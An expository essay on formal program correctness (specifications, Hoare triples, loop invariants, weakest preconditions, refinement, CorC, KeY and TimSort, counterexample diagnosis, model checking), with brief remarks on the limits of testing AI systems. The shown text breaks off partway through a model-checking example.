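# Correct-by-construction development and after-the-fact verification, from software to learned AI systems

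## Specifications, tests and proofs

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating what a program must do and proving that it does so. There are two main ways to produce a proved program. In correctness by construction, the programmer starts from a statement of what the program must do and derives the program in small steps, proving each one. In after-the-fact verification, somebody writes the program first and proves it afterwards. People in a third tradition trust neither the author nor the process, and ask for a proof that a small program can check. Some AI researchers now want guarantees of this kind for AI systems, whose behaviour nobody writes down line by line, but it is disputed whether the older methods can provide them.

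### A specification for division

A specification states precisely what a program must do, but not how to do it. For example, a program for whole-number division takes a number a and a divisor b, and computes a quotient q and a remainder r. Dividing 17 by 5 gives a quotient of 3 and a remainder of 2. The specification for this program has two parts. The precondition is what the program may assume before it runs, here that a ≥ 0 and b > 0. The postcondition is what must hold when the program ends, here that a = q·b + r and 0 ≤ r < b.

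Each part of this specification is necessary. Without r < b, a program could return q = 0 and r = a for every input. Without b > 0, no program could meet the specification when b = 0, since no r satisfies 0 ≤ r < 0. An unwritten condition is that a and b are constants. If a program could change them, it could satisfy the postcondition without doing any division, by setting a, q and r to 0 and b to 1.

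The simplest program for the job subtracts b over and over and counts the subtractions:

```
r := a; q := 0;
while r ≥ b do
    r := r − b; q := q + 1
```

For given a and b, the specification allows exactly one q and one r, but different programs can meet it. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1969) gives a quicker program that also meets the specification. It doubles the divisor until it exceeds a, then halves it back down, subtracting it from what remains of a whenever it fits. To divide a billion by 1, the simple program goes through its loop a billion times, while Dijkstra's doubles the divisor 30 times and halves it 30 times.

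The usual notation for such claims goes back to the British computer scientist Tony Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. A Hoare triple is now written {P} S {Q}, where P is the precondition, S the program and Q the postcondition. It means that if P is true before S starts, Q will be true when S finishes.

The triple covers only what is true "when S finishes", so it can hold for a program that never stops. If b is 0, the simple program subtracts nothing from r forever. It never gives a wrong answer, so the triple counts as true. Hoare's own division example had no precondition except that all the numbers were whole and not negative, and he acknowledged that his rules gave no basis for proving termination, meaning that the program eventually stops. *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019), a history of the method, sets out the distinction that later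 authors settled on. Partial correctness means that the program gives the right result if it stops, and total correctness means that it also stops. The standard way to prove termination, which Alan Turing sketched in 1949, is to find a quantity that falls with every step and cannot fall forever. In the division program, r is such a quantity when b > 0, because every pass lowers it by b and it never drops below zero.

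The last term is the loop invariant, a statement that is true before a loop starts and after every pass through it. For division it is a = q·b + r together with r ≥ 0. With 17 and 5, the pair (q, r) goes from (0, 17) to (1, 12), (2, 7) and (3, 2), and q·5 + r is always 17. The loop stops once r < b, which together with the invariant gives the postcondition. In *Euclidean division*, Jean-Christophe Filliâtre writes out the same problem for Why3, a program-verification tool, and has to supply this invariant and name r as the quantity that shrinks, along with the code. An invariant lets a short argument cover a loop that may run any number of times, which is why so much of the work of deriving a program, or of proving a finished one, goes into finding the invariant.

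### What testing leaves open

Most programmers instead convince themselves that a program works by trying it on some inputs, correcting it when it goes wrong, and stopping when it seems to work. Dijkstra wrote of this habit that tests serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence!" In his notes, this sentence, now often quoted on its own, is a corollary of an argument that starts with a piece of hardware.

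Dijkstra's university had installed a machine with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Testing the circuit exhaustively was possible in principle, but Dijkstra calculated that it would take more than 10,000 years, because there were 2^54 possible multiplications and each took some tens of microseconds. (At 20 microseconds each, the total is about 11,400 years.) The multiplier would therefore perform almost none of them during its working life. Its users still needed every possible multiplication to be correct, because nobody could know in advance which few they would need.

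The argument still holds, although the figure is out of date. A machine that tested a billion pairs a second would finish the 27-bit multiplier in about seven months, but it would need around 10^22 years for a 64-bit multiplier.

Testing can establish whether a program is correct if it has few possible inputs and keeps no memory between runs. For example, there are only 65,280 ways to divide one unsigned 8-bit number a by another, b, with b > 0, and a computer can check them all within seconds. Dijkstra was writing about mechanisms too large for that, and about testers who treat the mechanism as a black box, looking only at its inputs and outputs. Such testing may miss whole classes of critical cases. He concluded that the only hope lies in reasoning from the structure of the program.

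Larger programs are less likely to be correct. Dijkstra estimated that if each component is correct with probability p, a program of N components is correct with probability roughly p^N. For a thousand components, each 99% likely to be correct, that is about 1 in 23,000.

Testing can miss a small mistake in the division program. Suppose the programmer writes the loop condition as r > b instead of r ≥ b. The program now fails whenever a is a positive multiple of b. When dividing 12 by 6, for example, it stops with q = 1 and r = 6. If testers draw both numbers at random from the 27-bit range, only about one pair in seven million exposes the fault, so a million random tests will most likely miss it. Reasoning about the program text reveals the fault at once, because the loop can stop with r = b and the postcondition requires r < b.

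### What a run of successes supports

Dijkstra's remark concerns certainty. A developer who will accept a probability can learn a lot from tests. Suppose that a program fails on each input with the same probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n, as the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli set out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If p were as large as 3/n, that chance would be about 5%. So after 3,000 passes in a row, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the program fails on fewer than about one input in a thousand.

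For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Demonstrating a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, which assessors used as a target for the safety protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, then takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives a consistent range of 10,000 to 100,000. An automated test rig can run that many tests.

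The number of tests needed rises in proportion to the reliability claimed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, give the rule of thumb that an observer with no prior opinion, who has watched a system run for some length of time without failing, should give even odds that it will run that long again before its first failure. Even odds of a billion hours without failure therefore require a billion hours of failure-free observation, or about 114,000 years. That order of magnitude comes from practice, since the requirement they describe as most frequently quoted for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation, though it leaves out software faults. Testing many copies at once still takes a long time. For a system with one chance in a billion of failing on a ten-hour mission, Butler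 and Finelli calculate that 10,000 copies would have to run for 114 years before testers could expect to see a single failure.

These bounds also depend on the tests resembling real use. After a million random tests without a failure, the formula puts the faulty division program's failure rate below three in a million, which is true for random 27-bit pairs. But if a shopkeeper uses the program to pack eggs in boxes of six, it fails on every order that fills its boxes exactly. Littlewood and Strigini insist on the same condition, that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs in use. They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that someone relying only on observation has to run the repaired program for a long time to find out whether it did.

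AI systems are also difficult to test because they can fail in so many different ways. A developer who sees an AI agent delete a database can guard against that particular failure, but it is harder to estimate the chance that the next session will bring a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for putting an upper bound on that chance. The guarantee holds however often the developer checks the bound before deciding to stop testing. With an ordinary confidence bound, a tester who keeps checking and stops at the first favourable result will be misled more often than the stated error rate. The basic method needs test inputs drawn from the same distribution as inputs after release, and an extension covers known differences between the two. Developers must still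 know how the two compare, which I would not call a mild condition for a general-purpose agent whose users keep finding new things to do with it.

*Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), the text of a keynote for a software engineering conference, makes the stronger claim that the results of generative AI are predictions, so assurances about them can only be probabilistic. That seems right when the only evidence for an output is the model's track record. But if the output is a program, someone can try to prove that it meets a specification, and the proof does not depend on where the program came from.

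### Two questions about a program and its specification

Dijkstra described two ways of using a program's structure in *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness* (1968), the year before his notes on structured programming. All the work he knew of started with an algorithm and a specification and tried to prove that the algorithm met the specification. He proposed starting with the specification and deriving an algorithm that meets it.

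He conceded that some mathematicians would find his question less attractive because more than one algorithm can meet the same specification, as the two division programs do. He still thought it much more useful than the other question, since programmers usually have to construct the algorithm anyway. As evidence, he offered a multiprogramming system, which runs several processes at once, that he said his group had built this way and proved flawless. He admitted that this claim had raised many doubts.

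Correct-by-construction development and after-the-fact verification use the same logic. Apt and Olderog note that Hoare soon used his rules for both, first to prove a finished program correct and then to develop a program together with its proof. Either way, the proof covers every permitted input, which no feasible amount of testing can do for a large program.

Either way, the proof also rests on assumptions about the machine. Dijkstra noted that his doubling program relies on exact arithmetic for numbers up to 2a. If a machine stores only the numbers 0 to 255 and wraps round to 0 after that, dividing 200 by 1 makes the doubled divisor go from 128 to 0 and stay there, so the loop never ends. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply to that machine because the machine doesn't meet its assumption.

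### How a neural network gets its behaviour

In both questions, Dijkstra assumes a program whose text somebody can reason about, but developers do not produce a neural network by writing such a text. A network is a very large formula containing adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, coded as numbers, into an output through a series of layers that multiply and add, with a simple non-linear operation between layers. The weights usually start out random. The developers collect examples, each pairing an input with the output they want (for a language model, a stretch of text and the word that follows it). They also choose a loss, the number that training reduces, which is usually an average error over the examples. They then use calculus to compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. A gradient step moves all the weights a little in the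 direction that lowers the loss. For example, a toy network with one weight w might output w·x and have one training example, in which the input 2 should give 6. With w = 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The gradient is −16, so a step of one tenth of that size in the opposite direction raises w to 2.6, and the error falls to 0.64. Real training repeats such steps many times, mostly on small batches of examples, and can adjust billions of weights. Afterwards, the developers try the network on examples they kept out of training, which is testing by sampling, much as Dijkstra described it for the multiplier.

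## The case for deriving programs from specifications

People who derive programs from specifications think the best time to look for a proof is before the program is finished. A programmer who writes first and proves later can end up with a correct program whose structure makes the proof very hard to find. A programmer who chooses each line to fit the proof avoids this problem.

### Dijkstra's buffer

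In *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness*, Dijkstra derives a program in which two processes run in parallel. A producer puts portions of data into a buffer of unlimited size, and a consumer takes them out. The consumer must never take a portion from an empty buffer, whatever the speeds of the two processes. Dijkstra first introduces a variable n and changes it in the same action as the buffer, so that n always equals the number of portions. The requirement is then n ≥ 0. Only two actions change n. Putting a portion in adds 1, which cannot break the requirement, and taking one out subtracts 1, which breaks it only if n is 0. So the consumer has to wait when n = 0. To avoid wasting processor time on repeated checks of n, Dijkstra puts the consumer to sleep and records in a second variable, *hungry*, that it is ready for a portion. The take should now happen as soon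 as n ≥ 1 and *hungry* are both true. That can only come about when the producer adds a portion or the consumer becomes hungry, so he attaches a check to those two actions. He also adds semaphores, which are variables that make one process wait for another, to stop the two actions from overlapping. In the finished program, the producer sometimes carries out the consumer's take, which few programmers would have thought of at the start.

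Dijkstra thought that all non-trivial programming needs a good deal of mathematical invention, so he did not use "derive" to mean an automatic process. The programmer uses the reasoning to check each invention while making it. Dijkstra also admitted that he had done little more than spell out what competent programmers had been doing for years without noticing.

Niklaus Wirth, the Swiss designer of the language Pascal, described a related method in *Program Development by Stepwise Refinement* (1971). His main example was placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. He started with a few broad instructions and replaced each with more detailed ones until all of them were in a programming language, refining the data along with the instructions. He wanted programmers to treat every step as a design decision with alternatives, but he gave no formal test of whether a step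 was correct.

### Weakest preconditions

Such a test needs a way to calculate what a program fragment achieves, which Dijkstra (1975) gave in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*. For a program S and a condition Q, he defined the weakest precondition wp(S, Q) as the condition true of exactly those starting states from which S is certain to stop with Q true. S meets a specification with precondition P and postcondition Q, in the sense of total correctness, if P implies wp(S, Q).

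For simple statements, the calculation is mechanical and runs backwards from the postcondition:

- wp(x := E, Q) is Q with E written in place of x.
- wp(S; T, Q) is wp(S, wp(T, Q)).

For example, suppose a program must set m to the larger of x and y. The postcondition is that m equals x or y, m ≥ x and m ≥ y. A programmer might guess m := x. Substituting x for m turns the postcondition into "x equals x or y, x ≥ x and x ≥ y", which simplifies to x ≥ y. The guess works under this condition, which can therefore serve as its guard, the test that decides whether the statement runs. The other obvious guess, m := y, gets the guard y ≥ x in the same way. For any x and y, at least one guard is true, so the program is complete.

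Loops are harder because their exact weakest precondition refers to every possible number of passes, and programmers can rarely use it directly. Dijkstra therefore proved a theorem that needs only an invariant and a variant, his name for the decreasing quantity that shows termination. If each pass preserves the invariant and lowers the variant, the loop stops with the invariant true and its guard false.

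### When one program may replace another

The Finnish computer scientist Ralph-Johan Back used weakest preconditions in his 1978 thesis to define when a refinement step is correct. Joseph Morris and Carroll Morgan developed similar theories in the late 1980s, and the result now goes by the name of refinement calculus. Its central definition is short. A program S′ refines a program S, written S ⊑ S′, when

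wp(S, Q) implies wp(S′, Q), for every postcondition Q.

In other words, whatever S is certain to achieve from a given starting state, S′ is certain to achieve too.

One of Dijkstra's example programs finds the position of a largest value in a list, and leaves open which position to return if there is a tie. For the list 7, 3, 7, counting from 0, it may return 0 or 2. A program that always returns the first such position refines it. Both programs are certain to return the position of a largest value, but only the second is certain to return 0 for this list, so the first does not refine the second. A refinement can also work for more inputs than the original. The specification of division sets no requirement when the divisor b is 0, so a program that reports an error then can still refine it.

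Morgan let a specification stand inside a program as if it were a statement. In his notation, division is

q, r : [a ≥ 0 ∧ b > 0, a = q·b + r ∧ 0 ≤ r < b]

where ∧ means "and". Only the variables in front of the colon may change, which rules out the trick of setting a to 0 and b to 1. The specification is now itself the first program in a chain of refinements, and only the last one has to run on a computer.

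If somebody forgets b > 0, however, no real program can meet the specification when b = 0. By Morgan's definitions, the specification then counts as achieving every postcondition, and the programmer can keep refining it with valid steps, but none of them will lead to code. Nothing in the calculus reveals the mistake at the start, and the programmer may notice only that the derivation never ends.

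Two properties make the definition useful for building programs. The first is transitivity. If S₁ refines S₀ and S₂ refines S₁, then S₂ refines S₀, because implication is transitive. A programmer can take fifty small steps, prove that each version refines the one before it, and know that the last program meets the original specification without comparing the two directly.

The second is monotonicity, which means that refining a part refines the whole. Suppose a program runs S and then T, and somebody replaces S with a refinement S′. The weakest precondition of the original sequence for a postcondition Q is wp(S, wp(T, Q)). Here wp(T, Q) is itself a postcondition for S, and S′ does at least as well as S on every postcondition, so S′; T refines S; T. If S comes after T instead, the argument uses a property that Dijkstra listed for every statement, which is that wp(T, Q) implies wp(T, R) whenever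 Q implies R. Branches and loop bodies work similarly. So two people can refine two halves of a program without reading each other's work.

Monotonicity is also why the definition covers every Q, not just the postcondition someone cares about. Suppose S sets x to 1 and y to 0, while S′ only sets x to 1. Both establish the postcondition x = 1, but replacing S with S′ may break a later line that reads y.

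### Integer division, step by step

Derrick Kourie and Bruce Watson reduced this theory to a small set of rules in their textbook *The Correctness-by-Construction Approach to Programming* (2012). Runge, Bordis and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible Correct-by-Construction Programming*, list eight, each with the conditions that the programmer must prove before using it. Division needs three of the rules, for composition, assignment and repetition. The derivation starts from a specification with a hole S where the program will go:

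{a ≥ 0 ∧ b > 0} S {a = q·b + r ∧ 0 ≤ r ∧ r < b}

The postcondition has three parts. The first two are easy to satisfy, since q = 0 and r = a will do. Only r < b takes work. So the programmer keeps the easy parts as the loop invariant and leaves the third for the loop to achieve:

I: a = q·b + r ∧ 0 ≤ r

**Step 1: composition.** Split S into two holes, with I as the condition between them. The proof obligations are the two smaller problems that result:

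{a ≥ 0 ∧ b > 0} S₁ {I} and {I} S₂ {a = q·b + r ∧ 0 ≤ r < b}

Neither hole may change a or b, so b > 0 stays true throughout. (In a formal tool, the programmer would add it to I.)

**Step 2: assignment.** Fill S₁ with q := 0; r := a. The obligation is that the precondition implies I with 0 in place of q and a in place of r:

a ≥ 0 ∧ b > 0 implies a = 0·b + a ∧ 0 ≤ a

This is true.

**Step 3: repetition.** Fill S₂ with a loop. It should run for as long as the missing part of the postcondition is false, so its guard is r ≥ b. The variant is r. The rule has four obligations, in which r₀ stands for the value of r before a pass:

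1. The invariant is true when the loop starts. Step 2 has just established it.
2. When the loop stops, the postcondition is true: I ∧ r < b implies a = q·b + r ∧ 0 ≤ r < b. This holds, since the two sides say the same thing.
3. Each pass preserves the invariant: {I ∧ r ≥ b} body {I}.
4. Each pass lowers the variant without making it negative: {I ∧ r ≥ b ∧ r = r₀} body {0 ≤ r < r₀}.

The programmer can prove the first two before the body exists. The other two are its specification.

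**Step 4: the body.** Something has to make r smaller, and subtracting b is the natural choice. With r := r − b alone, the third obligation would require a = q·b + (r − b) and 0 ≤ r − b. The second of these is the guard again. The first is false, because a = q·b + r and the right-hand side is now too small by b. So q has to change as well. If E is its new value, then a = E·b + (r − b) must hold, which gives E = q + 1. The body is therefore q := q + 1; r := r − b, and the remaining obligations become

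I ∧ r ≥ b implies a = (q + 1)·b + (r − b) ∧ 0 ≤ r − b

I ∧ r ≥ b ∧ r = r₀ implies 0 ≤ r − b < r₀

Both are true, the second because b > 0. No holes are left:

```
{a ≥ 0 ∧ b > 0}
q := 0; r := a;
{a = q·b + r ∧ 0 ≤ r}
while r ≥ b do
    q := q + 1; r := r − b
{a = q·b + r ∧ 0 ≤ r < b}
```

A programmer who mistakenly chose the guard r > b, which random tests would probably miss, would be unable to prove the second obligation of step 3, before writing the loop body. If the precondition b > 0 were missing, the last obligation would fail.

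The rules did not pick the algorithm, though. Dijkstra's faster division program comes from a different invariant for the same specification, in which a new variable d takes the place of b:

a = q·d + r ∧ 0 ≤ r < d, where d is b multiplied by a power of two

Once the doubling is over, this is true with q = 0 and r = a. From then on, whenever d is halved, q must double to keep q·d the same, and whenever d is subtracted from r, q must go up by 1. The code follows almost by calculation once somebody has thought of this invariant, but there is no rule for finding the invariant.

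Dijkstra also found the design of a branching statement reasonably straightforward, while a loop needed what he called "the invention" of an invariant and a variant. He did not claim that all programs should be developed with his calculus, either. Invariants have remained the hard part. Bordis (2025), in *Scaling Correctness-by-Construction*, reports that when Back tested a teaching tool for refinement on programmers, they spent most of their time repairing wrong or incomplete loop invariants.

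### From abstract machine to code

Division is a single procedure, and its variables stay the same from specification to code. Most software keeps data between calls, and the best way to describe that data is seldom the best way to store it. The French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial developed the B method to handle this problem in whole systems, and set it out in *The B-Book* (1996). Its best-known users are makers of railway control software.

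A developer using the B method starts with an abstract machine, which has variables, an invariant that relates them, and operations with preconditions. The first proof obligations are that the initial values satisfy the invariant and that every operation preserves it. The developer then writes a more concrete machine, proves that it refines the previous one, and repeats these steps until the machine contains only constructs that a translator can turn into code in a language such as C or Ada.

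For instance, a ticket machine for a theatre with 500 seats could start with one variable, the set *sold* of seats already sold. Its operation *sell* requires that some seat is still free. It picks any free seat, adds it to *sold* and prints its number. If the machine sells the seats in order, it doesn't need to store a set, so the concrete version has just a counter n, which starts at 0. Its *sell* adds 1 to n and prints n. The developer links the two versions with a gluing invariant, here *sold* = {1, …, n}. The obligation for *sell* is that the abstract operation could have done whatever the concrete one does, and that the gluing invariant still holds afterwards. If n is below 500, seat n + 1 is not in *sold*, so the abstract machine could have picked it, and *sold* then becomes {1, …, n + 1}. The abstract machine only picks free seats, so it cannot sell a seat twice, and the concrete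 machine inherits this property without a separate proof.

Abrial's later method, Event-B, replaces operations with events. An event may happen whenever its guard is true, without being called. Some events can belong to the software's environment, such as a train passing a sensor, so a developer can model the whole system and decide later which parts will be software. When a developer refines an event, the new guard must imply the old one, and the new action must do something that the old action allowed. A refinement can also add events that were invisible at the more abstract level. These must not change the abstract variables, and the developer usually uses a variant to prove that they cannot go on forever and keep the old events from happening. As Bordis points out, Event-B refines descriptions of systems, while Kourie and Watson's rules work on the code of one algorithm at a time.

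### Where mistakes show up

The main advantage claimed for construction is that it finds errors early. Bordis explains that when a verifier rejects a finished program, the code may be wrong, the specification may be wrong or too weak, or the verifier may have failed to find a proof that exists. The developer often cannot tell which, and changes the code and the specification more or less at random until the verifier accepts them. In a derivation, a failed obligation belongs to one small step, so with the guard r > b, for example, the developer has only one line to check.

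This advantage is only partial. The composition rule lets the programmer choose any condition to go between two holes, and it gives no immediate sign that a choice is bad. If the programmer dividing a by b had chosen only 0 ≤ r at step 1, the first hole would have been easy to fill. But at step 3 nothing would have connected q and r with a, and the programmer would have had to go back two steps. A mistake in the original specification is worse, because every step can succeed and the finished program will still contain the mistake.

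Code written this way is also easier to prove correct. *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness* has a good example. Dijkstra knew that n was the number of portions in the buffer because he had introduced it for that purpose and changed it only together with the buffer. Someone who received the finished program would have to read all of it to check that no other line changed n. It seems wasteful to throw away what the programmer knew while writing and have somebody reconstruct it later.

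These are mostly arguments about how people work, and there is little evidence for them. Runge and colleagues write only that "it is argued" that construction improves programs and saves verification effort. The first experiments covered small algorithms, and participants in user studies liked the method but got stuck on some proofs.

### Loosening the rules

Fixed rules can also be a nuisance. Each rule adds only one construct to the program, so every assignment, branch and loop needs its own step. Bordis uses six steps for a method that adds one number to an array. Her research group, KIT-TVA at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, develops CorC, an open-source tool for Kourie and Watson's method that runs inside the Eclipse programming environment. CorC displays a derivation as a tree and passes each proof obligation to KeY, a verifier for Java programs. The border of a step turns green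 if KeY finds a proof and red if it doesn't. CorC automates much of the proving, but the programmer still has to carry out every step of the derivation.

Runge and colleagues offer two solutions. One, CbC-Block, adds rules for a block with its own precondition and postcondition. The programmer can fill the block with as many statements as seem manageable, including whole loops, and KeY checks them together. Five people who already knew CorC tried it, each writing one small algorithm with blocks and one without. All five solved both tasks and found the blocks useful, although they generally took longer with them, perhaps because the feature was new to them. The study is too small to settle much, but the researchers noticed that verifying the program took drastically more effort if a participant had to change the specification along the way. So deriving a program from its specification is most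 useful when the specification is right from the start.

The other solution, from Runge, Potanin and colleagues' *Traits for Correct-by-Construction Programming* (2022), replaces refinement rules with traits. Traits are bundles of methods that a programmer can combine into larger bundles or classes. A hole is an abstract method, which has a specification but no code yet. To fill it, the programmer writes a second trait with a method of the same name, and a verifier checks that method against its own specification. When the programmer combines the traits, the language checks that the abstract method's precondition implies the concrete method's precondition, and that the concrete postcondition implies the abstract one. This is still refinement, but it uses a feature that some programming languages already have. However, the researchers proved the approach sound only for a simple core language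 in which variables cannot change.

With traits, the programmer also decides how large each step should be. The researchers acknowledge that writing the whole method in a single step is essentially the same as traditional after-the-fact verification. I think this flexibility weakens the complaint about rigidity a good deal, but it also makes the two approaches two ends of a scale, and the programmer has to judge how much code to write before proving something.

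The group has since extended CorC beyond single algorithms. The version Bordis describes handles classes and inheritance, and can import and export Java code, so a team can derive the critical parts of a system and test the rest. It can also generate tests from a specification, which catch gross mistakes before anyone attempts a proof. A further extension covers product lines, which are families of programs that share code but differ in their features. KIT-TVA's *The CorC Ecosystem* describes work on secure information flow, and KIT-TVA's *Publications* includes papers from 2025 on properties other than giving the right result. Bordis says that Event-B, the tools for Morgan's and Back's versions of refinement, and stepwise derivation in the verification language Dafny have not become an alternative to after-the-fact verification. She leaves out the B method, which is the obvious exception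 because it has users in the railway industry.

The newest addition is a language model that writes individual statements. In *LLM-based Program Synthesis in Correctness-by-Construction Engineering*, Kodetzki, Grimm and colleagues took 57 holes from existing derivations, each of which needed only assignments or method calls. They gave each hole to each of four models ten times and checked the answers with KeY. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 450 of its 570 answers verified (79%). An older synthesis program based on a logic solver filled 6 of the 57 holes. Repeated attempts helped little, because a model filled most holes either every time or never. In the web version of CorC, a developer can now request such a statement and paste it into the derivation, where KeY checks it like any other. These holes correspond to step 4 of the division example, where a little algebra produced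 q + 1. The developer had already chosen the rules, the conditions between the holes and the loop invariants.

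## The case for verifying finished programs

Deriving a program from its specification doesn't help when the program already exists. Programmers wrote most of today's software without such a derivation, and nobody is going to rewrite it all. After-the-fact verification starts from this existing code. It lets programmers work however they like, and its tools check a program the same way whether it came from a library, a contractor or a language model.

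TimSort, a sorting routine, shows what verifying a finished program can achieve. In 2015 it was the default in Java, Python and Android, and ran on billions of devices. The computer scientists de Gouw and de Boer had already proved two other Java sorting routines correct with KeY, and tried TimSort next. They failed because it had a bug. TimSort looks for stretches of data that are already in order and stores their lengths in an array. Its programmers had sized this array using an assumption about how quickly the lengths grow. In rare cases the assumption was false, so the array was too small and the program crashed. *OpenJDK's Java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken* (2015) gives a repaired version that is no slower, with a KeY proof that this bug is gone. Python adopted the repair. Java's developers made the array larger instead, and other researchers later found an error in that correction.

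According to CWI, the Amsterdam research institute where the work took place, the proof needed more than two million applications of inference rules and thousands of manual steps. So KeY found nearly all the steps automatically, but the manual ones were still a lot of work for one routine.

Java's standard library also contains a highly optimised quicksort, and this one turned out to be correct. But the KeY project's *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct* reports that a loop invariant in the source code's comments is false, so the proof had to use a different one.

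### From annotated code to proof obligations

In deductive verification, a person adds assertions to the program text and a tool such as KeY works out what needs proving. In *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967), Robert Floyd drew programs as flowcharts and attached a statement to each arrow. For every box, somebody has to prove that if the statement on the way in is true, the statement on the way out will be true. If this holds for every box, it holds for every path through the chart, however long. Floyd noticed that the programmer needs to supply only the statements at the entrances and one in each innermost loop. A computer could fill in the others and try to prove them all.

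Many present-day tools work in much this way:

1. The programmer writes a precondition, a postcondition, and an invariant and a variant for each loop.
2. The tool calculates backwards from the postcondition, using Dijkstra's weakest preconditions, and produces a list of proof obligations.
3. It negates each obligation and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true.
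4. If the solver establishes that there are no such values, the obligation is proved. If it finds some, they are a possible counterexample. It may also run out of time.

Dafny and Why3 follow this route. KeY instead steps through a Java program with symbols in place of values, and lets the user guide the proof where automation fails. *On using VeriFast, VerCors, Plural, and KeY to check object usage* (2022) compared the four verifiers and found that KeY supports the most Java features. But KeY doesn't support generics, which let one piece of code work for many types of data, so a separate tool has to remove them first.

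### The faulty division program

Suppose somebody hands over the division program with the faulty guard r > b. Given a = 7 and b = 3, it lowers r from 7 to 4 to 1 and correctly returns q = 2 and r = 1. Given a = 6 and b = 3, it lowers r from 6 to 3 and stops, because 3 > 3 is false. It returns q = 1 and r = 3 instead of q = 2 and r = 0.

To verify the program, a developer adds annotations, here in simplified form:

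```
requires a ≥ 0 and b > 0
ensures  a = q·b + r and 0 ≤ r < b

r := a; q := 0;
while r > b
    invariant a = q·b + r and r ≥ 0
    variant r
do
    r := r − b; q := q + 1
```

The tool produces the same four kinds of obligation as the repetition rule in a derivation. Three of them are true: the invariant holds at the start, and each pass preserves it and lowers the variant. The remaining one is that the postcondition holds at the end:

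a = q·b + r ∧ r ≥ 0 ∧ r ≤ b implies a = q·b + r ∧ 0 ≤ r < b

This is false, because r ≤ b allows r = b and the postcondition does not. A solver searching for values that make the left side true and the right side false can find a = 6, b = 3, q = 1 and r = 3. The program stops in this state when it divides 6 by 3, and the solver can find it without anyone running the program.

Hoare also expected failed proofs to help people move programs between machines. Programs often rely by accident on a peculiarity of one machine, such as how it handles numbers too large to store. An attempt to prove such a program correct using only axioms that hold on every machine will fail, so its owner learns of the problem before moving it.

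### What a failed proof reveals

The solver could have returned less helpful values. The invariant doesn't require q ≥ 0, so a = 0, b = 3, q = −1 and r = 3 also violate the obligation for the postcondition. But the program never reaches this state. When run with a = 0 and b = 3, it stops at once with q = 0 and r = 0, which is correct. A developer who tests the counterexample's inputs would therefore see a correct result, even though the program is faulty.

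This kind of confusion is behind Bordis's complaint that a failed proof does not show the developer what to change. Supporters of after-the-fact verification can answer that tools can narrow down the possible causes. In *Your Proof Fails?*, Petiot, Kosmatov and colleagues (2015) sort failures into contradictions between code and specification, weak annotations on a loop or a called procedure, and limits of the prover.

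In *Explaining Counterexamples with Giant-Step Assertion Checking*, Becker, Belo Lourenço and Marché (2021) separate these causes by running the program twice on the solver's values. The first run executes the program normally and checks every assertion. If an assertion fails, the code and the specification disagree. The second run jumps over each loop or call in one "giant step" instead of executing it, and takes the results from the counterexample, provided that the annotations allow them. If only this run fails, the annotations are too weak. If neither fails, the counterexample is worthless, and the problem may lie with the prover.

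For a = 0 and b = 3, the ordinary run succeeds, while the second run jumps to q = −1 and r = 3 and violates the postcondition. The verdict of a weak annotation is correct but misses the bug. But once the developer adds q ≥ 0 to the invariant, the only counterexamples left are real ones, in which a is a positive multiple of b.

The results of such methods are encouraging for small programs. Petiot and colleagues made 928 altered versions of 20 correct C programs of 35 to 100 lines, each with a single change. The verifier proved 80 of these anyway. Of the other 848, the researchers' tool, which generates its own tests, found a reason for the failure in 824 (97.2%), nearly always a disagreement between the code and the specification. Huang and Meyer (2022), in *A failed proof can yield a useful test*, turned the solver's counterexamples into runnable tests for 40 faulty versions of nine programs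 in the language Eiffel, at about a second each. Twenty-seven of the tests failed when run, exposing an actual violation. The other 13 passed, and in each case a specification was too weak. Becker and colleagues had less success with a test suite for SPARK, a version of the language Ada designed for verification, where their tool could not yet categorise the counterexamples for 154 of 247 checks. All these experiments used small programs, and the first two used faults researchers had planted one at a time, so a failed proof of something like TimSort may be much harder to diagnose.

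A failing test also doesn't show whether the code or the specification is wrong, only that they disagree. Huang and Meyer's main example is a bank account with several deliberate mistakes. One test withdrew money and the balance went up, because the code had a plus sign where it needed a minus. Another deposited −5, so the balance fell although the postcondition required it to rise. The code for deposits was fine, but the specification needed a precondition that ruled out negative amounts. In a third test, an account transferred money to itself, and the remedy was again a precondition. Someone has to decide what the bank wants in such cases. A programmer deriving the account from the same specification would have had to make the same decision, but probably earlier.

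Developers can investigate failed proofs systematically without research tools. AdaCore's *How to Investigate Unproved Checks*, from the SPARK documentation, recommends first running the code on representative inputs with assertions switched on, then looking for a precondition, postcondition or invariant that is too weak.

### Model checking

Deductive verification requires someone to write loop invariants. Model checking, which two groups in the United States and France developed independently around 1980, does not require them. A model checker starts from a program's initial states and follows every possible step until it has visited every state the program can reach. If it finds a forbidden state, it returns the path that led there. Otherwise, it has proved the program safe.

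It is especially useful when several processes run at once, because testers cannot easily control the order of their steps. Suppose that Dijkstra's buffer has two consumers, A and B. Each first checks that the number of portions n is at least 1, and then takes a portion as a separate step. The buffer holds one portion and the producer has stopped. A model checker records n and how far each consumer has got, and explores as follows:

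1. At the start, n = 1 and neither consumer has checked.
2. Either consumer may go first. Suppose A checks and finds a portion.
3. Now either A takes the portion, which is harmless because B will then find the buffer empty, or B checks too and also finds a portion.
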